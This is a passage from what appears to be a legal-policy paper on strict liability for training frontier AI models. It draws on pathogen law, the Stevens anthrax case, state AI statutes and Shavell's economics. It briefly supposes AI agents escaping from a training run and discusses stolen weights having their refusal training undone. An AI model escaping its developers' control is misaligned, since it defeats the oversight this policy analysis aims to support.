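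The seven days start when the hospital identifies the plague, not when the sample arrives. The hospital therefore commits no crime by holding plague it has not yet recognised, and it cannot plead ignorance afterwards. This avoids much of the unfairness of punishing people for possessing something whose nature they could not have known.

The exemption covers specimens that laboratories receive for diagnosis, verification or competence testing, but not listed agents that a research laboratory deliberately makes without registering. An AI developer makes its model deliberately, as the research laboratory does, but it may not know what the model will be able to do, just as a diagnostic laboratory may not know what a specimen contains.

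### The new policy on pathogen research

A federal policy adopted in 2026 covers researchers who create something more dangerous than they expected. An executive order of May 2025 had suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a germ new, more harmful properties. A notice from NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, lists the steps the agency took that May and June to carry out the order (*USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute over the new rules, agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, and those pauses were to continue.

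The White House approved the lasting policy on 20 July 2026. It replaced a 2024 policy on risky pathogen research, according to the health department's preparedness office (ASPR, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). The new policy denies federal money to research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society (United States Government, 2026). The outcomes include making a germ spread more easily, making it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. An independent body must review research that might produce one of these outcomes before an agency can fund it.

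If researchers find that their work may meet the definition of banned research, they must halt it immediately and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Researchers who fail "to recognize and report" an unexpected result can lose their current funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. A scientist could lose a grant for not noticing such a result, which is stricter than the criminal law on select agents. But losing a grant is much less severe than prison, so the strictness is easier to defend.

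An equivalent policy for AI would not cover most frontier developers, because they do not depend on federal grants. The government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded pathogen research of this kind. The pathogen policy also does not prohibit purely computational work, such as training a model to design viruses, unless it involves a foreign institution, person or country of concern. Making one of those viruses in a federally funded laboratory could be prohibited.

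*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of the research. The select agent list remains in force alongside the new policy. A test based on consequences can cover a germ that nobody thought to list, but researchers may struggle to tell whether their work falls under it. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (SEJ, 2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the wording is too vague. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy could prove too loose or too strict in practice, 虎嗅网 reported. Microbiologists complained that the ban would hinder work on future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign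 collaboration*.

The policy gives agencies 180 days, into January 2027, to write their own guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until that guidance and the review body are in place. A separate NIH draft, *Request for Comment* (2026), proposes extending the agency's biosafety rules to all biohazards while reducing paperwork for low-risk research.

### A report-and-destroy rule for developers

A developer without a licence might finish a model on 1 March and learn on 10 March that it can help a novice make a pathogen. Under a rule copied from the hospital's, the developer would have to lock down the weights and tell a government agency that day, then delete the model or transfer it to a licensed holder by 17 March. It would owe no penalty for the nine days before the discovery.

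A statute would have to define what counts as discovering a dangerous ability in a model. A blood sample either contains plague or doesn't, but a test of a model produces a score, and a better test may later produce a higher one. If the law did not specify which tests count and what score triggers the duty, a developer could describe every alarming result as preliminary. The statute would also need to cover results from outside testers, who may find the ability first.

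A developer that transferred the model would also have to delete its own copies, including backups, fine-tuned versions and any checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) that had the same ability. The developer could still use its code and data to train the model again, so the law would need to require permission for retraining, much as it does for restricted experiments.

Pathogen law also exempts some pathogens that have been made harmless. The rules do not cover a pathogen if the laboratory inactivates it by a validated method and tests confirm that it is no longer viable. A laboratory can also ask the health secretary to exclude a weakened strain, but the rules apply again if anybody restores the strain's virulence. A developer could similarly try to remove the dangerous ability from a model's weights and have outsiders try to restore it. Training the model to refuse would not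 be enough, because someone who stole the weights could undo that training.

The larger difficulty is that a hospital loses almost nothing by destroying a blood sample, while a developer might lose a model that cost $500 million to train. If the developer thought there was a one-in-five chance that a test would force it to delete the model, the expected cost of running the test would be $100 million. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of tort liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks. A destruction rule would discourage them even more. The law would have to require testing, and even then a developer might choose tests that were unlikely to find anything.

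The history of the select agent list suggests a better rule for valuable models. When the government added the SARS virus to the list in October 2012, it gave holders until 4 December to declare the virus, and gave those not yet registered until 3 April 2013 to meet all the requirements. It did not order them all to destroy the virus within a week. A developer could likewise report and secure its model at once, then have six months to qualify for a licence, and would have to delete the model only if it failed to qualify. This would remove much of the reason to avoid testing, but not all of it, because a licence might be expensive or the government might refuse one.

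### *United States v. Stevens*

None of these rules compensates a victim if a dangerous pathogen gets out. In the autumn of 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax to Florida, New York and Washington. Robert Stevens, a photo editor at the publisher American Media in Boca Raton, inhaled spores from one of the letters and became the first of five people to die.

His widow, Maureen Stevens, sued the federal government and the Battelle Memorial Institute, a private research organisation. She alleged that the strain came from the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, that samples had gone missing there as early as 1992, and that poor laboratory security had let someone take the anthrax. She accused Battelle of failing to check the backgrounds of people it hired to work with anthrax. The government replied that it owed no duty to a stranger and had no control over an unidentified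 criminal. A federal appeals court asked the Florida Supreme Court whether state law recognised such a duty.

In *United States of America v. Maureen Stevens*, the Florida court held by four votes to one that laboratories handling anthrax owed Robert Stevens a duty of reasonable care. Anstead (2008) wrote that anyone whose activity creates a "foreseeable zone of risk" must take reasonable care, and that the duty grows with the risk. Choosing to keep and handle anthrax was a positive act, so the laboratories owed Stevens this duty even without a special relationship with him. Potential victims could do almost nothing to protect themselves once the anthrax was loose. The duty applies to a laboratory that "manufactures, grows, tests or handles" such material, whether or not it sells or releases any.

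The ruling concerned negligence, so Maureen Stevens would still have had to prove carelessness and causation. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal court that had asked the question, applied the answer in 2009, but no trial followed. The judge was about to decide whether to dismiss the case or send it to trial when the government settled in 2011. It paid $2.5 million while denying negligence, according to ProPublica's *Government settles case brought by first anthrax victim for 2.5 million*.

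Causation might have been hard to prove. The FBI blamed Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army laboratory who killed himself as investigators closed in. The family's lawyer took the FBI's conclusion as confirmation of an inside job. According to CBS News, Ivins's lawyer maintained that he was innocent. The government also argued that taxpayers were not liable for an employee's unpredictable violence, according to PBS's *Government Settles Anthrax Suit for $2.5 Million*. Even after investigators had conducted more than 10,000 interviews, people still disputed where the powder came from.

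Anstead conceded that strict liability was "the first cause of action that comes to mind" in a case like this. But the federal government had not consented to strict liability suits, and Maureen Stevens had dropped that claim against it. Justice Wells, the dissenter, thought the court should have applied strict liability anyway, because anthrax is ultrahazardous. Yet he would have protected fewer people, because he thought strict liability extended only to those whom the laboratory should recognise as likely to be harmed, not to the general public. That limit might have excluded a man opening letters some 900 miles from Fort Detrick.

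That dissent matters to legislators who want strict liability for stolen weights, because the victims could be anywhere. Unless the statute makes clear that any injured person can claim, a developer might avoid liability by arguing that it could not have identified the victims beforehand.

The select agent rules provide for registration, fines and prison, but they do not make a laboratory strictly liable to people its pathogens injure or require it to insure against those injuries. If a laboratory followed every rule and a thief still stole a pathogen that injured someone, then to recover damages from the laboratory, the victim would have to persuade a court to treat keeping the pathogen as an abnormally dangerous activity.

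### Differences between germs and weights

| | Select agents | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Tests can match a sample to a species on the list | An inspector has to run the model, and may still miss an ability |
| Copying | A tiny sample can grow into a large stock, given skill and equipment | Anyone with access can make an exact copy |
| Destruction | Heat or chemicals kill a sample, and tests can confirm it | Deleting a file is easy; proving that no copy remains is not |
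| Detection of misuse | Illness may reveal a release, and the strain may point to a laboratory | The harm may not reveal that anyone used a model, or which one |
| Holders | A limited group of registered laboratories | A few frontier developers, but anyone at all after an open-weight release |
| Legitimate uses | Mainly research, vaccines and diagnosis | Almost any kind of office or scientific work |

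Pathogens can be copied, much as model weights can. According to PBS, lawyers for the Stevens family argued that someone could have taken a tiny amount of anthrax from the laboratory and grown trillions of spores from it. An inventory might not reveal such a theft, just as it would not reveal a copied file. The select agent system has this weakness, and it relies more on background checks and limited access than on counting vials. Those two measures would also work for model weights.

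A much bigger difference is that dangerous models are harder to identify than dangerous pathogens. An inspector can have a laboratory test an unlabelled vial against the list, but may need a great deal of computing power and weeks of testing to tell how dangerous an unlabelled file is. A register of weights would therefore depend heavily on what developers reported about their own models. Surprise inspections could check locks, access logs and known copies, but they would be poor at finding an undeclared dangerous model.

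When the law should apply depends mostly on how many people hold the weights. Before release, a government could license the few companies that hold frontier weights and inspect them much as it inspects laboratories. After an open-weight release, thousands of people might have the file, and most of them would mean no harm but have no secure building to keep it in. If the government ordered holders to report and destroy their copies within seven days, only the law-abiding ones would comply.

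## Deciding which model weights are covered

A law that applies from training needs a definition that a developer can apply before its model exists, because nobody can list dangerous models the way the select agent list names germs. California's frontier AI law requires officials to review the law's definitions every year, and the first report is due by 1 January 2027. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the officials must consider whether a person can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

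A law could define dangerous models by the computation used to train them, by what they can do, or by what their developers made them for. Computation is a poor measure of danger, but it best meets California's criteria, and Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* describes it as the most common legal definition.

### Computation

Training computation is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to produce a model's weights. For a language model, a rough estimate is six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights and 40 trillion word fragments would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The developer can also multiply the number of chips by their average speed and the training time. For example, 50,000 chips averaging 4 × 10^14 operations a second for 70 days would perform about the same number of operations.

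The developer has to reserve those chips in advance, so it can make the estimate before training starts, and an inspector can check the estimate without running the model.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe computation as an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. They normally treat a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. They exclude a model that can only play chess or forecast the weather, even if training it took 10^24 operations.

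Work published in 2026 suggests that the proxy is getting worse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1 per cent of the computation used in pre-training. It also describes how developers can get comparable abilities far more cheaply through distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the threshold rules it compared imposes any duty based on inference, the computation a model uses to answer. It still describes thresholds as a useful first screen.

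*The Closing Window* (2026) identifies two conditions for training thresholds to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters of chips, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Better enforcement might help with the first condition, but it cannot make models below the threshold safe.

None of these works measures how closely capability follows computation, and larger initial training runs still help. A threshold is probably a fair guide to which companies will first produce a new dangerous ability, but a bad guide to who will have it a few years later. If an ability takes 3 × 10^26 operations to produce in 2026 and the requirement falls by two-thirds each year, a developer would need only about 3.3 × 10^25 by 2028, well below the American threshold of 10^26.

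Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations now, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold will therefore cover more and more ordinary models while missing more of the dangerous ones. The European Commission has to adjust its threshold when technology changes, whereas California officials can only recommend a new one to the legislature.

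### Capability

A capability test measures something much closer to what people fear. The large developers already use such tests. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. To check whether a model has crossed one, a developer might compare novices who use the model to plan a biological experiment with novices who have only a search engine.

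A developer can test partly trained versions of a model and extrapolate from smaller models, but it cannot test the finished weights until training ends. Outsiders can check the result only if they have access to the model. Even then, a test may flag a model that does well on a virology exam but is no help with laboratory work, or miss a dangerous ability that nobody knew how to bring out.

This matters less for a harm-based rule, because the court decides after the harm. The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act defines a frontier model as one that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and can cause harm on the bill's catastrophic scale. Once a model has helped someone kill 300 people, the victims' lawyers should be able to prove that without much difficulty. Under an act-based rule, the developer needs to know before training whether it is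 about to commit an offence, so a legislature would have to base coverage on computation or penalise the developer only for what it does after discovering the ability, as the plague rules do with hospitals.

The EU AI Act uses both training computation and capability to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses this risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it does match them.

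Officials deciding whether to designate a model consider criteria in an annex to the Act, including the number of weights, the training data, test results, autonomy and market impact (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The Act presumes market impact once a model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so the presumption can't apply to a model used only internally by its developer. Kierans and colleagues also find it unclear how most of the other criteria would lead to a designation.

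### Purpose

Under a purpose test, coverage depends on why the developer built the model, which the developer knows from the start. Investigators can infer the purpose from training data, internal messages and marketing, but usually only once they already suspect something. The test, like the British offence of making an image generator, misses companies that build dangerous general-purpose models for innocent reasons.

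Frontier AI laws mainly use purpose to exclude specialised models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies only to "foundation" models, which are trained on broad data, designed for general use, and adaptable to many tasks. New York and Illinois use the same definition. The ARCH Act has an exclusion for models "designed and deployed exclusively for a single, well-defined task", but it is badly drafted because it exempts them from the category "high-capability AI model", which the bill never defines.

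These exclusions for specialised models make sense for weather forecasting, but much less sense for a model trained only on viral genomes to design new viruses. California's law would probably not cover such a model, however much computation its training took, and the ARCH Act might not either.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, set a general reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, but a threshold of only 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Varying the threshold by type of training data is still worth copying, because a developer knows what data it will use and an inspector can examine it. Investigators would not have to prove anyone's intent.

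### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

In 2024, California nearly imposed substantial duties on developers before they could train certain AI models. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before first training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol. The attorney general could have sued violators.

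The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics argued the threshold might capture routine development as technology advanced, while missing smaller models with worrying abilities. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by the technology industry association CCIA, gives his reasons as the bill's breadth and its failure to target risk appropriately. Newsom also warned that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as expensive ones.

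The state bills that followed emphasized transparency more and liability less. SB 53 became law in September 2025. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and a thorough rewrite the following March, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the first law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York rewrite and the Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027.

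All three laws use a threshold of 10^26 operations and count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train a model of that size, even if it never releases one. But most of the duties apply only to companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out about California. A start-up with billions from investors and no customers could train the most capable model in the world and avoid most of these duties. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie report, lists which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages these risks for years.

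| Law or bill | Before or during training | While the developer holds or uses the model | At release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Security, shutdown capability and a safety protocol | Risk assessment before use | Safeguards; no release if the risk is unreasonable |
| SB 53 | No separate filing | Published safety framework; regular summaries of risks from internal use | Transparency report |
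| RAISE Act, as amended | Disclosure statement | Much the same as California | Transparency report |
| Illinois law | Disclosure statement | Summaries as in California; framework and yearly audit from 2028 | Transparency report |
| EU AI Act | Notice within two weeks of knowing the model will pass 10^25 | Risk assessment and security for models within the Act's scope | Technical documentation and a summary of training data |
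| ARCH Act | None | None | None |

The European notice can be due before training begins. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the Commission's reasoning that large runs take considerable planning, including allocating computing power in advance. But the Act's other duties for these models depend largely on whether they are placed on the European market. The Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as using it in processes essential to a service for customers. A model that a company only trains and stores would not normally count as placed on the market.

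The disclosure statement is the closest thing in these laws to an act-based rule on training. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), no large frontier developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current statement. The penalty is $1,000 a day, and the section does not require proof of harm or carelessness. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a nearly identical rule. The statement is a registration rather than a licence, and it identifies a company's owners, addresses and contacts. A company that failed to file for a year would owe $365,000, which is trivial for any business with $500 million in revenue.

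None of the laws in force makes developers liable for the harm their models cause. In California, the main penalty is up to $1 million per violation under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and only the attorney general can recover it. New York's penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, and the statute gives victims no right to sue over a breach. The Illinois bill contained the same terms when it passed its first chamber, though it preserved other legal remedies. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026, but its guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law. Of the laws and bills in the table, only the ARCH Act would create a new claim for victims.

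### Three models under each definition

Suppose a large developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model that turns out to be a mediocre writing assistant. The developer removed the material on pathogens and hacking from the training data, and thorough tests find no dangerous abilities.

A start-up then downloads an older open-weight model, which the same developer trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. The start-up spends 10^23 operations fine-tuning it on virology papers, and the resulting model can help a novice make a pathogen. On the chips described earlier, at $3 per chip-hour, the fine-tuning costs about $210,000.

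Finally, the large developer distils its best model into a small one. Training the best model took more than 10^26 operations and cost several hundred million dollars. Distilling it takes 5 × 10^24 operations and costs about $10 million. The small model has the same dangerous ability as the start-up's.

| Definition | Large, harmless model | Start-up's fine-tuned model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
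| SB 53, amended RAISE Act and Illinois law | Included | Missed, with a total of 3.01 × 10^25 | Probably missed |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Included | Missed | Included |
| EU AI Act | Included unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal | The start-up takes on no duties; the original developer already has them | Missed unless the Commission designates it |
| ARCH Act | Not a frontier model | The start-up is exempt; the original developer may be liable | Included |
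| Capability alone | Not included | Included, if tests find the ability | Included, if tests find the ability |
| Purpose alone | Not included | Included only if the start-up wanted a weapon | Not included |

If the aim is to identify dangerous weights, the three state laws misclassify all of these models. California's legislators anticipated part of the problem, declaring in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

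The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) offered a partial solution by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing. This would have included the $10 million distilled model, but not one that cost $4 million. The 2026 rewrite removed the provision.

The ARCH Act does better because its computation test applies to the developer's record, not to the model. A company that has ever done a training run above 10^26 operations can be liable for a dangerous model of any size. This produces some arbitrary results. If the large developer had done the virology fine-tuning itself, it would be strictly liable for a resulting catastrophe, but the start-up is not.

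Mistakenly covering a harmless writing assistant matters much less if liability depends on harm than if it depends on the act of training. A legislature could therefore set a low threshold for liability to pay compensation without much unfairness, but not for criminal liability.

The state laws are also unclear about whether a small company becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning a very large model. Suppose the start-up had spent its $210,000 fine-tuning an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. California counts the original run as well as later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so on a literal reading the start-up might be a frontier developer. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", which suggests that another company's run should not count. Davis Wright Tremaine advises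 that companies which only build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers, but this does not clearly cover a company that changes the weights. The ambiguity matters little under a transparency law, but under strict liability for a catastrophe it could decide who pays billions of dollars.

Under Europe's clearer rule, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, that is about 6.7 × 10^25. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, so hardly any fine-tuner will reach the threshold. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* adds that the guidelines provide fallback thresholds for companies that cannot be expected to know or estimate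 the original figure. The rule is easy to apply, but it classes even a very dangerous fine-tune as a minor modification if it uses too little computation to reach the threshold.

### Who counts as the trainer

Many models have more than one trainer. Suppose Company A trains a base model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. Company B, which has trained its own models at that scale, uses reinforcement learning to make A's model much better at biology. B licenses the result to Company C, a start-up, which distils it into a smaller model. Thieves steal the smaller model from C and use it to kill 300 people.

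The ARCH Act addresses this with a "chain of development", made up of the frontier developers whose work on a model or its predecessors contributed to the capabilities or deployment arrangements that led to the harm. It includes those that made the base model, substantially enhanced it, or released the weights that made the harmful deployment possible. A company is excluded if its contribution was so remote that no reasonable judge or jury could find it a proximate cause of the harm.

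Companies A and B are therefore in the chain, unless the theft defeats the whole claim. If the damages were $4 billion and A's share were a quarter, the victims could collect the full $4 billion from B, and A would then owe B $1 billion. A court would also consider how closely each company's actions preceded the harm when setting the shares.

Company C would owe nothing under the Act, even though it made the stolen model and kept it on its servers, because it has never carried out a run above 10^26. The victims could still sue C for negligence. The bill also exempts universities, and cloud companies that only supply computing power. The bill's sponsors evidently wanted to put the cost on the companies with the most money and the most influence over a model's abilities, but in cases of theft this exempts the company that was best placed to prevent it.

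If the killings happened in the sixth year after release, Company A could also argue that its liability had ended. The bill's clause on open weights makes a developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm within five years of release, including harm from models derived from the released weights. The victims would reply that the general strict liability clause has no time limit. A court might well side with A, since judges often let a specific provision override a general one, but the bill should state which clause prevails.

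A sale of the weights could leave an even bigger gap, because under the ARCH Act a frontier developer must have carried out a large run and must also develop, maintain or control a frontier model. Suppose a developer sells its only frontier model, with all copies, to an investment firm that has never trained anything. The buyer would not qualify because it has never carried out a large run, and the seller could argue that it no longer controls a model. If thieves then stole the weights from the buyer, the victims would have to persuade a court that the seller still qualified because it had developed the model.

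Under the original RAISE Act, if a developer transferred full intellectual property rights in a model and kept none, the buyer became the "large developer" and took over its duties. A strict liability law would do better to make the buyer liable without releasing the seller. Otherwise a developer worried about a model it had trained could escape liability by selling it to a company with no assets.

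## Effects on developers' decisions and compliance

A developer facing strict liability for training might sell its model to a company with no assets, tighten its security, train a smaller model, skip a test, move abroad or decide not to train at all. The rule does good only if it encourages the useful responses more than the evasive ones.

### How carefully, and how much

Economists distinguish between how carefully people do something (their level of care) and how much of it they do (their activity level). Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, argued that negligence controls care but not activity level. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing to the pedestrians he still occasionally hits, so he has no financial reason to consider them when deciding whether to drive. Under strict liability, he would drive only when the trip was worth more to him than the damages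 he could expect to pay. Careful taxi firms likewise pay nothing under negligence for the accidents they still cause, so fares are too low and people take too many taxis.

The argument is strongest when the victims are strangers who can do little to protect themselves. Diners who know a restaurant is risky can eat elsewhere. Pedestrians can walk less, though strict liability weakens their reason to do so. The victims of a stolen model can't take such precautions, because they never dealt with the developer and probably never knew the model existed.

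Strict liability can also improve precautions that courts rarely observe. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, gives the example of a construction firm with an old crane. Under negligence, the firm may keep the crane because victims would struggle to prove that it clearly needed replacing. A strictly liable firm will replace it if a new crane costs less than the accidents it would prevent. AI companies make many similar decisions, such as how quickly to investigate an odd alert or how many engineers can copy the model's weights.

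The activity level in training includes how many models a company trains, how large they are and how long it keeps weights it no longer uses. A court is unlikely to find a company negligent for training six models when four would have been enough.

Shavell also rejects the American rule that exempts common activities from strict liability, a rule that no other country appears to share. If strict liability would make one developer safer, it would do so no matter how many others were training similar models. This is a good answer to Ramakrishnan's point that dangerous training may become common, but it is for legislators to consider, since American courts still apply the rule.

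### A 1 per cent chance of theft

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that thieves will copy a model's weights before its release and use them to cause $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million. A rule that imposes liability only from release onward does not cover any of it.

Now suppose that the developer expects to earn $300 million from the model after the costs of training. For another $100 million, it could buy security that cuts the chance of theft to 0.2 per cent and the expected harm to $100 million. A second, less valuable model would earn only $150 million but would carry the same risk and need the same security. A developer that could pay any damages in full would respond to each rule as follows:

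| Rule | Model worth $300 million | Model worth $150 million |
|---|---|---|
| Liability from release, and no other claim | Trains it without the extra security | Trains it without the extra security |
| Negligence, if a court would expect the extra security | Trains it with the extra security | Trains it with the extra security |
| Strict liability from training | Trains it with the extra security | Does not train it |

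Even with good security, the less valuable model costs society more than it earns: it brings in $150 million but costs $100 million in security and $100 million in expected harm. A negligence rule does not deter the developer from training it, because a careful developer pays for the security but not for the remaining harm. Strict liability that begins at training deters the developer by making it pay for that harm as well.

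Imposing liability only for releasing a model could even increase the risk of theft. Such a rule makes release more expensive without raising the cost of storage, so a developer may hold its models back for longer, which gives thieves more time to steal them.

In practice, nobody knows the chance of theft. A developer that put it at one in 10,000 would see an expected cost of only $5 million and change very little. Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that liability has the advantage of not requiring people to agree about the risks beforehand, because damages depend on actual injuries. That is true of compensation, but deterrence still depends on what the developer believes, and the companies most eager to train may be the least worried about the risks.

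Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, concedes that AI companies may be unable to prevent hackers working for a foreign state from stealing their models, and suggests some direct regulation and government help with security. Against those hackers, liability works mainly by changing developers' activity level, giving them a reason to train fewer dangerous models or delete them sooner.

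### Can negligence reach the decision to train?

Strict liability would add less if a court could find it careless to train the $150 million model at all, but Weil doubts that courts would consider that question. When the driver of an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have done. Weil expects them to be just as narrow about AI and to ask whether the company used well-established safety practices.

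Ramakrishnan replies that the line between care and activity is partly a matter of description. Releasing a dangerous model can be described as either "too much release" or careless release, and the usual jury instructions do not mention the distinction. Society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, so courts do not hold people liable merely for driving, but it has not accepted the risks of unpredictable AI. He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, a defence he thinks would invite punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. The developers all claimed instead to have taken reasonable precautions.

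Most of this concerns models that companies had released, but one case that Ramakrishnan cites fits training better. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman in the road. Lord Reid remarked that if people could not play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. The cricket club sold nothing, so the remark applies to an activity that a defendant carries out on its own premises. But the club won, because the chance of hitting somebody was so small. A developer would make the same argument about a 1 per cent chance of its model being stolen, and the victims would reply that a stolen model can do much more damage.

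Ramakrishnan is probably right that courts can find an extreme decision negligent, such as resuming a training run the day after agents escaped from it. Negligence law is much less likely to stop a developer from training the $150 million model, because few juries would decide that a well-guarded project was not worth starting.

### Gains to outsiders

Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it does to outsiders but receives nothing for the benefits it gives them. Suppose the $150 million model would also find software flaws, saving other companies $80 million. Society would then gain $30 million from training it, but a strictly liable developer would still expect to lose $50 million, so it would not go ahead. Negligence would allow the training, but only by chance, since it would also allow it if outsiders gained nothing and society lost $50 million.

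Ramakrishnan treats this as a major reason to prefer negligence. Judges in negligence cases can limit liability when it would suppress valuable activity, for instance by ruling that a whole class of defendants owes no duty of care. They may get the balance wrong, but he thinks strict liability is inherently unbalanced.

Shavell proposes keeping strict liability and adding a subsidy for benefits to outsiders. If a blasting job causes $5,000 of harm and brings outsiders $1,000 of benefits, the blaster should bear a net cost of $4,000. Strict liability alone charges $5,000 and negligence charges a careful firm nothing, but strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy produces the right amount. Weil takes the same view of AI, and would use grants, tax credits or prizes to reward development that benefits the public. Excusing developers from paying for harm is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it helps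 dangerous projects most.

The theory is sound, but it requires someone to subsidize AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's summary of its ARCH Act lists no subsidy among the key provisions, and a state legislature may well find it easier to make these companies pay damages than to subsidize them. Shavell accepts that without a subsidy, the better rule depends on how large the harms and benefits are.

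The objection is weaker for theft before release. Weil points out that if developers can reduce a risk without giving up much of the benefit, liability mostly pushes them to do so. Better security does not make a model worse at finding software flaws. The objection matters only for projects like the $150 million model, which strict liability would stop even after the developer had paid for better security.

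### Sanctions for acts and sanctions for harm

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) sets out the factors that should determine whether the law intervenes before a dangerous act, after it, or only once it causes harm.

If the person acting understands the danger better than the state does, the state should usually wait until harm occurs, because harm is evidence that the act was dangerous. This favours damages for most AI risks, since a developer knows more about its model than any official. Theft may be an exception, because an intelligence agency may know that foreign hackers are already inside a company's network. Shavell favours earlier intervention when the state knows more, but he adds that the state could sometimes just tell people about the danger. In the hacking case, warning the company might be enough.

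A penalty for the act can also be much smaller than damages for the harm. In Shavell's example, an act benefits a person by 50 but has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. Damages deter only people who could pay at least 500, whereas a penalty of 100 that is sure to be imposed deters anyone who has at least 50. This is a strong argument for act-based rules when a catastrophe would cost more than the developer is worth.

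Harm-based rules are usually cheaper to administer than act-based rules. Most models will never cause a catastrophe, so courts would rarely have a case to hear, while an act-based rule requires officials to look for every covered training run.

### Why a flat penalty is not enough

Suppose a state fined any unlicensed developer $500 million for creating a frontier model. If the state always detected the offence, the fine would discourage training about as much as liability for the theft risk would. But once the weights existed, the developer would owe the same amount whatever it did next, even if it spent $100 million on security or kept the model off the market. A company short of cash might release the model sooner to raise money for the fine.

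A legislature could avoid this by making the penalty depend on what the developer does after training. The figures here are only illustrative:

| What the developer does | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Creates the weights without a licence | $200 million |
| Reports the model and deletes it within a week | Half of the creation penalty back |
| Keeps the weights encrypted and offline | A further $100,000 a day |
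| Keeps the weights without those protections | A further $1 million a day |
| Releases the weights | A further $2 billion |

Under this scale, protecting the weights for a year would save the developer about $329 million, more than three times the cost of the extra security in the earlier example, and deleting them would save more. A developer that had already broken the law would therefore still have a financial reason not to behave worse.

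A developer that owed a fine for creating a model would still have a reason to guard the weights if it also owed damages for any later theft. Criminal law often combines penalties for conduct with penalties for the resulting harm, as when it punishes attempted murder but punishes murder more severely.

### Incentives to test

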